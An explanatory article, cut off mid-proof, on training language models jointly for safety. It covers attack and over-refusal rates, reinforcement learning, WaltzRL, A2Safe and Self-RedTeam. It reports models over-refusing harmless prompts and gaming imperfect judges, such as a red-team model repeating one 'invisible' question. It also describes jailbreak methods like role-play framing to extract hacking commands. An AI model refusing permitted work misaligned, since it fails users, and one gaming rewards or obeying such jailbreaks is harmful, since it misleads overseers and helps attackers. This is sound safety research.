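# Training AI agents together for safety: methods, results and risks

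## Safety training, agents and games: the basic ideas

Joint safety training is a group of machine-learning methods that train two or more language models in the same run so that at least one of them becomes safer to use. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it; chat assistants are the most familiar kind. In some methods, one model attacks another by writing prompts meant to draw out bad answers, and the model under attack learns to resist them. In others, one model advises another by reading its draft answers and suggesting improvements. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, an advising system from Meta and Johns Hopkins University that still uses both models after training ends. All these methods build on older ideas from safety training, reinforcement learning and game theory.

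### Two ways for an assistant to fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that words a harmful request so that a safety-trained model answers what it would refuse if asked directly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a user who asks a chat assistant for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model with ordinary safety training refuses this request. The user can then ask for a scene from a novel in which a retired hacker talks an apprentice through the job, command by command. If the model writes the scene with real commands, the user gets the instructions anyway. Role play is one common jailbreak method among many.

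Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues give the example "How can I steal someone's heart?", and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process". The test prompts in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) include ones about shooting in competitive games and liquidating assets in venture capital.

Suppose the developer reacts to the novel scene by training the model to refuse more. The model now declines the hacking scene, but it also declines to help with the love letter. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the training data, which usually pair harmful questions with refusals. The model learns to associate refusal with certain cues in the questions. Some of these cues indicate harm, but others, such as the word "steal", just happened to occur in the harmful examples and occur in harmless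 questions too. More training of the same kind strengthens the association with both kinds of cue.

Researchers track the two failures with two rates:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer.
- Over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refuses.

Lower is better for both, and either is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. An assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues remark, completely useless. If a paper reports only a falling ASR, its model may therefore be better or may just refuse more often.

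*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.032), so one rate cannot be used to estimate the other. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7 per cent of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 per cent of the harmful ones. This is consistent with the trade-off described above, which concerns what happens to a single model when training pushes it towards refusal. The audit compares finished models from different developers, some of which tell harmful prompts from harmless ones better than others.

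The choice of test prompts affects these scores as much as the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on three sets of attacks and measured an ASR of 39.0 per cent on WildJailbreak, 40.4 on FORTRESS and 0.0 on StrongREJECT. Its ORR was 45.3 per cent on a hard subset of OR-Bench and 6.0 on the harmless part of FORTRESS. For *OR-Bench* (2024), a language model rewrote harmful prompts into safe ones that an overcautious model would probably still refuse. It was instructed to avoid words that signal harm or harmlessness, such as "illegal" or "ethical". Most benchmarks of this type test each prompt once, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they cannot show whether a small change of wording would change the model's decision to refuse.

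Some papers combine both failures into one score, usually called F1, but they don't all compute it the same way. Zhang and colleagues take the harmonic mean of 1 − ASR and 1 − ORR. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead treats refusal as a detector of harmful prompts and combines its precision and recall, so the score depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test. The two scores are not comparable. Combining the rates also loses information. In the second paper, the separate rates show that a method named R2D refuses harmful prompts well but often greatly increases refusals of harmless ones.

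### Training one model

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a single model is trained for safety in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect good answers to sample prompts and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar answers more likely. In the second step, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learns from their choices to score the preferred answer higher. For a prompt that seeks illegal information, the preferred answer is a refusal.

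The last step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. That something may be the scoring model just described, a safety classifier, or another language model with written grading instructions. The word "judge" covers all of these. In one line, the aim is:

max over π of E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π(·|x)

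- x is a prompt from the training set D, and y is an answer to it.
- π is the model under training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y.
- r(x, y) is the judge's score, the reward.
- E is the average over many prompts and answers.
- π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before RL began.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves away.
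- β is the price of moving away.

An invented example shows how β works. The judge gives a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and the starting model refuses a certain prompt 50 per cent of the time. If training raises this to 90 per cent, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the divergence, counting only "refuses" and "answers" as outcomes, is 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, much less than the 0.4 gain in reward. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy refuses only about 62 per cent of the time.

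The penalty is needed because the judge only approximates what developers want, and without a constraint the model will learn to produce whatever scores well. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) saw this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, when they used RL to train a model to write questions that provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Questions from the untrained model succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time. With the weakest penalty they tried, the trained model succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to repeat a question about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

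Single-model RL is also limited by D, because the model practises only on prompts collected beforehand. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts should adapt to the model's current weaknesses, which a fixed set cannot do.

Many deployed systems add a safeguard, a separate classifier that reads the prompt and the answer and replaces any answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely used example. A safeguard can lower ASR but not ORR, because it can only add refusals. When Zhang and colleagues added Llama Guard 4 to the untrained Llama model, average ASR fell from 26.5 to 9.0 per cent and average ORR rose from 25.7 to 29.8 per cent. Long answers are affected most, since one risky paragraph causes the whole answer to be replaced, including the harmless parts.

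### Games between models

A second model that learns can supply what a fixed set of prompts lacks. In the objective, x now comes from an attacker instead of D, or an adviser adds comments to the prompt before the final answer. Each model's reward then depends on what the other does, which makes this a game in the mathematical sense.

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game this need not hold, so both players can gain or lose together. Players have a shared interest when the same outcomes are good or bad for both of them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

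The two prompts from the beginning make a small zero-sum game. An attacker chooses which kind to send, and a defender chooses whether to refuse. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff, then the defender's.

| Attacker sends | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt in disguise | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Harmless prompt that sounds harmful | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

If a defender cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the attacker can beat it every time it follows a fixed rule, by sending only harmless prompts if it always refuses and only harmful ones if it always answers. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses between its two options at random with equal probability, and the average payoff is zero. A defender that can tell the prompts apart gets +1 on every prompt. In this game, no refusal rate helps the defender as much as learning to tell the prompts apart,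 but only because the attacker also wins when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, build this into their attacker–defender system, Self-RedTeam. Its attacker works from both harmless and harmful prompts, so that refusing everything is no longer a good strategy for the defender.

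Researchers disagree about whether attack and defence are zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that they are not. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad answer but also useless to anyone with harmful aims. They therefore reward the attacker only when the defender mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues prefer the zero-sum form because it lets them prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores zero, and "safely" means safely according to the reward model. If the reward model is poor, the defender can still give many harmful answers at equilibrium because the model scores them highly.

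An adviser and the model it advises have something closer to a shared interest. Zhang and colleagues describe WaltzRL as a positive-sum game, in which the adviser earns reward when its comments improve the other model's answer. But a shared interest does not guarantee a good result. If the adviser writes useless comments and the other model ignores all comments, neither can gain by changing its behavior alone. Better comments would still be ignored, and using the useless ones would not improve the answer. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the pair is no safer than one model alone.

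### What counts as joint training

In this literature, an agent is a model acting in a role, with its own instructions and usually its own reward. In joint training, two or more agents learn in the same run, each from the behaviour of other agents that are also learning. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires that at least two parts of the system adapt and keep reshaping each other's development, which "merely exchanging information or interacting" does not achieve.

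That line excludes agents that only talk to each other at inference time, meaning when the finished system answers users. Two copies of a model can draft, criticise and revise without further training. Zhang and colleagues use such a pair as a baseline, and it lowers both ASR and ORR compared with the model on its own. Joint training has to be compared with that baseline, because part of the benefit comes from the conversation alone.

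Alternating rounds of attack and patching come closer to training agents together. Paulus and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to train an attacker against the current model, train the model on the prompts the attacker found, and repeat. While one side learns, the other is a frozen partner, an agent that takes part but whose weights stay fixed. Liu and colleagues object that the attacker perfects exploits against a model that is about to change, and the defender is always catching up with the last round. Zheng and colleagues also train in rounds, with each side learning against the other's previous version, but they update both sides in every round. The difference between the two procedures is one of degree, because they become hard to tell apart if the rounds are short enough.

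The third method that resembles joint training has one model critique itself. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues have a model answer a harmful prompt, criticise its answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They repeat this with other principles, then fine-tune a model on the final rewrites. The criticism produces better training data, but the model gets no reward for criticising well. In the RL stage that follows, a model compares pairs of answers and its preferences supply the reward for harmlessness, but again only the answering model learns from that reward. Self-play also uses a single set of weights for both roles, but it counts as joint training because each role has its own reward and the weights learn from both.

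### Origins

Zong and colleagues trace the idea of improving two networks by making them compete to the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied a related idea to AI safety in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and each agent trains to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as a hypothesis to test. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a classifier as judge. Given six pixels of an image, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. Later work defined the game more precisely. *Avoiding Obfuscation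 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of debate rules as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentioned the zero-sum game without analysing it.

Two 2022 papers extended this work to chatbots. At DeepMind, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another while a classifier picked out the harmful replies, a practice known as red teaming. They did not change the tested chatbot, but they proposed training both models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, so that the system would keep finding and fixing failures. In December, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which showed that a model's written criticism could replace human labels of harm.

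The language of games followed in 2024, when *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* proposed that adversarial players, cooperative players and Nash equilibria could each address a different alignment problem. That June, Zheng and colleagues built an attacker and a defender as separate language models and trained them as a zero-sum game, with a bonus for varied prompts to keep the attacker from repeating a few. They also proved that an idealised version approaches a Nash equilibrium, with the distance after T rounds shrinking in proportion to 1/√T. The proof averages the models from all rounds and assumes that every training step finds its exact optimum, which real training does not do. Only the defender was meant for users, and the attacker was needed after training only for further testing.

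## How a feedback agent and a conversation agent are trained together

WaltzRL trains two language models to produce an answer together. The conversation agent drafts an answer, and the feedback agent checks it before the user sees it. If the feedback agent finds a problem, it advises the conversation agent on how to rewrite the answer. Zhang and colleagues, who presented the method at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, start both agents from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then train each with its own weights and reward.

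### From draft to final answer

Before training, the two agents differ only in their system prompts, the instructions that precede every conversation. The conversation agent's prompt instructs it to answer as well as it can while staying safe, to use helpful advice without mentioning it, and to address only the user's question. The feedback agent's prompt is much longer. It lists fourteen kinds of forbidden content, from violent crime to false information about how to vote, but permits analysis, history and news reporting on any topic. It also instructs the agent to treat safety and over-refusal as equally important and to ignore other aspects of quality.

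An exchange has four steps:

1. The conversation agent writes a draft answer to the user's prompt.
2. The feedback agent reads the prompt and the draft. It writes out its reasoning, sets two true-or-false flags, "unsafe" and "over-refusing", and adds its advice.
3. If both flags are false, the draft goes to the user unchanged.
4. If either flag is true, the conversation agent receives the advice and writes a new answer. It sees neither the reasoning nor the flags.

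Zhang and colleagues keep the feedback agent's reasoning private so that the agent can think at length and pass on only a summary. The exchange could continue for several rounds, but they allowed at most one in their experiments because they had limited computing power. The user therefore gets either the draft or a single revision, which the feedback agent does not check.

Two of the paper's examples show revisions that a safeguard could not have produced. In the first, a user asks for legitimate methods to disguise the source of income, and the conversation agent refuses. The feedback agent reasons that its guidelines forbid helping with crimes but allow discussion of lawful methods, so it raises the over-refusing flag and suggests a general account that mentions blind trusts and offshore accounts. The revised answer explains both and repeatedly warns the user to obey tax law. In the second,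 a user asks for password-cracking code, using a character from the television series *Mr. Robot* as cover, and the draft answer contains the code. The feedback agent flags it as unsafe and suggests history and analysis instead. The revised answer describes where the technique came from and how to defend against it.

The feedback agent sometimes writes part of the answer itself. In one case, a user asked for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, and the conversation agent refused. The feedback agent's advice included a sample reply about differing perspectives, and the conversation agent followed it closely in its revision. Zhang and colleagues present this as turning an over-refusal into compliance, but the revised answer weighs both sides and doesn't give the one-sided list the user asked for.

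### What each agent earns

Both rewards depend on WildGuard, a classifier that reads a prompt and an answer and labels whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The prompt's source, not WildGuard, determines whether the prompt counts as harmful. Of the 20,000 training prompts, half are attacks from WildJailbreak and half are harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. An answer counts as unsafe if WildGuard labels it harmful, and as over-refusing if the prompt is harmless and WildGuard labels the answer a refusal.

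The conversation agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 for any other answer. A flat refusal of a real attack therefore gets the same reward as a careful answer that gives the user the harmless part of what they asked for.

The feedback agent's reward has three parts:

R = α · DIR · label + λ · label + γ · format

- DIR, the Dynamic Improvement Reward, is the score of the revised answer minus the score of the draft. It can be 1, 0 or −1, and it is 0 if there was no revision.
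- label is 1 if both flags match the judge's verdict on the draft, and 0 otherwise.
- format is 1 if the output is valid JSON, a machine-readable text format that lets the program find the flags and the advice.
- α, λ and γ are weights, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1.

DIR is "dynamic" because it depends on a conversation agent that is also learning. The same advice can earn 0 early in training, when the conversation agent ignores it, and 1 later. Subtracting the draft's score doesn't change which advice is best for a given draft, because that score is fixed before the feedback agent starts to write. It only stops the feedback agent from getting credit for answers that were already good.

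### A worked example

The table gives the feedback agent's reward in five situations, assuming all three weights are 1 and the agent always writes valid JSON. The last column shows what the reward would be if DIR were added without being multiplied by label.

| What happens | DIR | label | Reward (DIR × label + label + format) | With DIR simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad draft repaired, flags correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
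| Bad draft repaired, flags wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad draft not repaired, flags correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Good draft left alone, flags correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Good draft spoiled by a false alarm | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A repair can happen despite wrong flags, for example when the feedback agent mistakes a needless refusal for an unsafe answer but gives advice that still leads to a good answer. Addition would give this a reward of 2, the same as correct flags without a repair. Multiplication reduces the reward to 1, which any valid JSON gets. The feedback agent is therefore rewarded for an improvement only if it also identified the fault correctly. Correct flags matter after training because there is no judge then, and the flags alone decide whether the conversation agent revises its answer.

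Multiplication also removes the penalty for spoiling a good draft, which is less welcome. DIR can be −1 only if the draft scored 1, meaning the judge found it neither unsafe nor over-refusing. But the conversation agent revises a draft only if the feedback agent raised at least one flag. Whenever DIR is −1, the flags must therefore disagree with the judge, so label is 0 and the product is 0.

The paper's appendices define the judge's labels and list the weights, but they do not restore the penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe DIR as a way to "penalize feedback that worsens" an answer, and DIR alone would do so. But under the combined reward, a feedback agent that raises a false alarm loses only the label reward it would have earned by leaving the draft alone. This is a deduction from the published formulas, not an experimental finding.

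### Why training has two stages

In stage 1, Zhang and colleagues freeze the conversation agent and train only the feedback agent, using half of the prompts and all three parts of the reward. The feedback agent learns to write valid JSON and to set its flags correctly. It needs to learn this first because once the conversation agent has learned to answer well, few drafts contain the faults that the feedback agent is supposed to recognise.

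Stage 2 trains both agents on the other half of the prompts. For this stage, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0, which removes the separate reward for correct flags, because they expect the growing share of good drafts to distort it. A feedback agent that never raised a flag would be right most of the time and keep earning the reward.

An invented batch of 100 drafts shows the size of the problem. Ninety drafts are good and ten are bad, and any bad draft that the feedback agent flags correctly gets repaired. With the actual weights, the average reward per draft is:

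| What the feedback agent does | With the label reward (λ = 0.25) | Without it (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Never raises a flag | 0.325 | 0.100 |
| Flags only the ten bad drafts | 0.415 | 0.165 |
| Flags all 100 drafts | 0.190 | 0.165 |

With the label reward, a feedback agent that never raises a flag gets more than three quarters of the reward a perfect one gets. Without it, that agent is rewarded only for valid JSON, so removing the label reward does what Zhang and colleagues intended. But an agent that objects to every draft now gets exactly the same reward as one that objects only to the bad ones. In stage 2, a false alarm doesn't directly reduce the feedback agent's reward, even if it ruins a good answer. An agent that is unsure about a draft does best to raise a flag, since doing so may add 0.65 to its reward and won't reduce it.

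Some indirect pressures work against this. The feedback agent starts stage 2 with the flags it learned in stage 1, and the KL penalty discourages it from drifting far from its reference model. The conversation agent scores 0 if bad advice spoils its final answer, so it has a reason to learn to ignore it. The measurements are mixed. Compared with a pair that skipped stage 2, the fully trained pair revised more of its answers to the harmless OR-Bench prompts (43.1 against 29.9 per cent) and slightly fewer of its answers to WildJailbreak attacks.

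### How the weights change

At each training step in stage 2, the agents work through a batch of 32 prompts, the judge scores the results, and both agents update, so each agent works with a slightly different partner in the next batch. Stage 2 is therefore joint training in the strict sense, whereas stage 1 trains one agent with a frozen partner.

In the paper, the pair's goal is the sum of both agents' rewards over all rounds, minus a KL penalty for each agent. Taken literally, this sum would count a good answer twice if the conversation agent needlessly revised it and it stayed good. In practice, training avoids this by splitting every exchange into single-agent samples and scoring each one separately.

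A sample for the feedback agent consists of the prompt and the draft as input and everything the agent wrote about them, including its private reasoning, as output. The conversation agent learns from two kinds of sample:

- In a draft sample, the input is the user's prompt and the output is the draft.
- In a revision sample, the input is the prompt, the draft and the advice, and the output is the final answer.

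The program randomly picks either a draft sample or a revision sample from each exchange. Draft samples train the conversation agent to answer well without help. Their reward depends only on the draft, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a fault for the feedback agent to find. Revision samples train it to use advice well. When Zhang and colleagues used only one kind of sample, the combined test score was slightly lower.

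Each agent then updates its weights with REINFORCE++, an algorithm that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, designed to use less memory and computing time than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant method for training language models by RL. Such algorithms need to compare each reward with what the model usually gets, because a reward of 0.5 is good if the usual reward is 0.2 and bad if it is 0.9. PPO trains an additional network to predict the usual reward, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. Another common method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Hu and colleagues object that these groups are small, often four or eight answers. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards in each group, so when the rewards are nearly the same, it greatly magnifies trivial differences. REINFORCE++ compares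 each output with the whole batch instead.

The calculation has three steps. For token i of an output (a token is a word or part of a word), the program first subtracts the KL penalty from the reward:

Aᵢ = R − β · Σ log( π_old(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ), summed over all tokens yₜ from i to the end

It then normalises the result over the batch:

Âᵢ = (Aᵢ − mean of A in the batch) / (standard deviation of A in the batch)

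Finally, it adjusts the weights to increase the average over all tokens of

min( sᵢ · Âᵢ , clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âᵢ ), where sᵢ = π_new(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ)

- R is the reward for the whole output, so all its tokens share it.
- π₀ is the reference model, π_old is the agent that wrote the output, and π_new is the agent during the update. All probabilities are conditional on the input and the earlier tokens.
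- β is 0.01, a weak penalty.
- clip limits sᵢ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is 0.2. If a token in a successful output had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.24 brings no further gain in this update.

Suppose a stage-2 batch contains 32 feedback outputs, all in valid JSON. Four correctly flag a bad draft and repair it, earning 0.75 each, and the other 28 earn 0.1 each. With no KL penalty and outputs of equal length, the mean reward is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.21. After normalisation, the four repairs score about +2.6 and the rest −0.38. Those 28 outputs may include both false alarms and correct decisions to leave a good draft alone, and the update treats them identically. Over many samples, the equal updates against both cancel out, so the feedback agent gets no signal from good drafts about which decision was right.

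Hu and colleagues expect batches of at least 1,024 outputs, so that the mean and standard deviation are stable. WaltzRL's batches of 32 make both noisier. But the algorithm needs only one output per prompt, which saves a lot of computation when each output requires an exchange between two models. In Hu and colleagues' test on a chat benchmark, it scored 46.7 with one output per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four. Zhang and colleagues note that their way of splitting exchanges into samples would also work with GRPO or PPO.

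### Three versions of the feedback reward

Zhang and colleagues froze the conversation agent and trained the feedback agent with three versions of the reward to find out what each part of the reward contributes. They tracked how often revision improved or worsened an answer, and how often the flags matched the judge's labels.

| Reward | Usefulness of the advice | Accuracy of the flags |
|---|---|---|
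| α · DIR · label + λ · label + γ · format (stage 1) | Slightly lower | Highest |
| α · DIR · label + γ · format (stage 2) | Higher | In between |
| α · DIR + γ · format | Higher | Lowest |

Under each of the three rewards, revision improved more answers than it worsened. The flags were least accurate when the reward did not depend on them, even though only this version keeps the negative DIR for making a good draft worse. This is probably because either flag triggers a revision, so if only the result of the revision counts, the feedback agent earns no extra reward for correctly reporting whether a bad draft was unsafe or over-refusing.

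Zhang and colleagues conclude that DIR must depend on correct flags, and that it makes sense to start with the reward that produces the best flags and then switch to the one that produces more useful advice. The experiment supports the multiplication better than it supports setting λ to 0. They dropped the label reward because good drafts become more common as the conversation agent learns, but the conversation agent in this experiment was frozen.

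Research on other tasks has found the same tension between judging a draft and improving it. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues trained a feedback agent, which they call a critic, to comment on solutions to school mathematics problems. The model that solved the problems stayed frozen, and a program checked its answers. One reward they tried was the score of the revised solution minus the score of the original, the same formula as DIR. This made the critic too cautious. It rarely caused the solver to abandon a correct answer, but it didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. A reward given mainly for corrections had the opposite effect, and the solver abandoned more correct answers. With either reward, the critic became better at recognising one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

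Xi and colleagues also address the problem by training in two stages. Their critic first learns only to judge whether a solution is correct, and in the second stage it is also rewarded for the result of the revision. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they keep the reward for correct judgements in the second stage, and they add a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. A critic whose false alarm spoils a correct solution therefore loses reward for both the wrong judgement and the wrong final answer. For a model with seven billion parameters, they report gains of 9.02 per cent on tasks like those in training and 5.70 per cent on others. Keeping the judgement reward is less risky in their setting because the frozen solver continues to make mistakes at the same rate, so the critic cannot come to rely on withholding criticism.

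*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward for a critic that helps a model build web pages. Rewarding only correct judgement worked better than rewarding only helpful advice on one benchmark, but worse on another. Introducing the two rewards in stages worked better than mixing them from the start. Neither this experiment nor Critique-RL concerns safety, and a program can check the results of their tasks by running code or comparing answers. WaltzRL has to rely on a classifier, which the agents may learn to exploit.

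### An improvement reward for questions about images

*A2Safe* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) describes the system most similar to WaltzRL so far, which answers questions about pictures. Safety is harder to judge here because a harmless picture and a harmless question can be dangerous together. A model may also learn to refuse whenever a certain object appears in a picture, even if the object is unrelated to the risk.

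A2Safe has three agents. An evidence agent records what the picture shows, what the user seems to want, and how the two are related. A response agent uses this record to draft an answer. A policy critic can then check the draft against the evidence and the safety rules. It recommends a direct answer, a limited answer or a refusal, and gives instructions for a revision. All three agents run on the same frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Training changes only each agent's adapter (a small set of extra weights) and the router, a small network that decides whether a draft needs review.

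Like WaltzRL, A2Safe trains in two stages. In the first, the agents learn their roles from labelled examples, each of which comes with two altered copies. In one copy, an irrelevant detail is changed, such as the background of the picture, and the safety decision must stay the same. In the other, a small change creates or removes the danger, and the decision must change too. The second stage adds a reward for improvement and trains the router, but keeps the first stage's training objectives, as Critique-RL does.

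Xu and colleagues define the improvement reward as

R_imp = J(revised answer) − J(previous answer)

The score J adds points for correctness (weight 1.0), safety (1.5) and helpfulness (1.0). It subtracts points for needless restrictions (1.0), for claims that the evidence does not support (0.5) and for computing cost (0.05). Some of these come from fixed rules and others from a judge model. There are two main differences from WaltzRL:

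- The policy critic and the response agent both learn from the improvement. WaltzRL uses the improvement only for the feedback agent and rewards the conversation agent for the quality of its answer.
- Xu and colleagues do not multiply the improvement by the correctness of a flag. If a revision makes a good answer worse, the reward is negative and both agents bear the cost.

After training, the system keeps the adapters and the router but no longer needs the altered examples or the rewards. For every question, the evidence agent writes its record and the response agent writes a draft. The router then uses the risk, the quality of the evidence and the agreement between the two agents to estimate whether a review is worthwhile. It can send the draft straight to the user, ask for one round of criticism and revision, or allow up to three. In tests, 78.4 per cent of answers to harmless questions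 went straight to the user, compared with 8.7 per cent of answers to unsafe ones. The policy critic therefore doesn't read most answers to harmless questions, whereas WaltzRL's feedback agent must read every draft because its flags determine what happens next.

Xu and colleagues also adapted WaltzRL to images and trained it with the same base model, data and limit on interaction between agents. The table shows safety on SIUO, a benchmark of pictures and questions that are harmless separately but risky together, and refusals on MOSSBench, which contains harmless questions that look sensitive. The last two columns give the average score on five general benchmarks and how much more text each system generates than the base model.

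| System | Safety on SIUO | Refusals on MOSSBench (%) | General ability | Additional tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.88 | 27.00 | 76.27 | 0 |
| WaltzRL adapted to images | 94.28 | 18.33 | 77.68 | 84.7 |
| A2Safe | 95.72 | 14.67 | 78.34 | 27.8 |
| A2Safe without the improvement reward | 92.40 | 24.33 | 76.88 | 51.9 |

The improvement reward matters most for over-refusal. When Xu and colleagues removed it, A2Safe refused 24.33 per cent of the harmless questions instead of 14.67, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. The average number of review rounds also rose, from 0.74 to 1.36, yet the answers were worse. Removing the evidence record reduced safety on SIUO more than removing the improvement reward did, lowering it to 90.84.

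A2Safe beat the adapted WaltzRL on every measure in the table, but this does not show that its improvement reward is better, because A2Safe also had the evidence record and the altered training examples. Xu and colleagues did not test WaltzRL with either, and they acknowledge that the safety scores depend on the model used as the judge. The router more clearly explains why A2Safe needed less additional text. When they replaced it with a fixed two rounds of review for every question, safety on SIUO barely changed, at 95.88, but the additional text rose from 27.8 to 86.5 per cent, about as much as the adapted WaltzRL needed.

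## Training a defender against an attacker that keeps learning

The feedback agent in WaltzRL and the policy critic in A2Safe stay in use after training because they check answers. An attacker instead learns to write prompts that make the defender fail, and the defender learns from those failures. Developers usually deploy the defender without the attacker.

The defender needs to fail sometimes because RL learns from differences in reward. GRPO, for example, has the defender write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If all the answers in a group of four get the same reward, none is better than average and the weights don't change. A defender that answers a prompt safely 99 per cent of the time will write four safe answers in about 96 per cent of such groups. If it succeeds only half the time, all four rewards are the same in one group out of eight. The defender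 therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of prompts as it masters them, whereas an attacker that keeps learning can find new prompts that the defender still sometimes gets wrong.

Three systems from 2025 and 2026, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, train a defender against an attacker that keeps learning. They differ in whether one model plays both roles and whether the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

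### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues released Self-RedTeam in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A single set of weights plays attacker and defender, and the instructions in front of it determine the role. A round has four steps:

1. The program picks a seed, which is a plainly worded request from WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless requests of similar form, such as one for a program that reads public government files.
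2. Under the attacker's instructions, the model rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a disguised request with the same aim, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. Under the defender's instructions, the model answers the rewritten prompt.
4. WildGuard, the classifier that also serves as WaltzRL's judge, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

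The model reasons before it writes in both roles, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees the reasoning, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The defender gets the rest unchanged, so that it also practises on plain requests.

The main reward has two parts. The defender gains or loses an amount *a* depending on whether its answer is safe, and an amount *b* depending on whether its decision to refuse or not was correct. The attacker gets the opposite reward.

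| Prompt | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b | −a − b |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | a − b | b − a |
| Harmful | Harmful | −a − b | a + b |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | a + b | −a − b |
| Harmless | Refusal | a − b | b − a |
| Harmless | Harmful | b − a | a − b |

The harmless seeds discourage the defender from refusing everything, because each needless refusal gets 2b less reward than a helpful answer. The second row shows a weakness of the design, since a careful answer that addresses only the harmless part of a harmful request gets a lower reward than a flat refusal. WaltzRL rewards the two equally.

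The table omits two smaller rewards. Both roles get one for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer. The attacker gets the other if WildGuard puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed, which discourages the attacker from winning by changing what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues then train the shared weights on both roles with REINFORCE++, which WaltzRL also uses. They normalise each role's rewards separately, which they found critical for a single model learning from opposite rewards.

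### What the safety theorem proves

To prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, Liu and colleagues use a simplified game in which the judge's score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x is −1 if the answer is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe. A bare refusal scores exactly 0. The defender tries to maximise the average score, V, and the attacker tries to minimise it. The proof takes two steps:

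1. A defender that refuses every prompt scores 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender cannot gain by changing its strategy, so V must already be at least 0.
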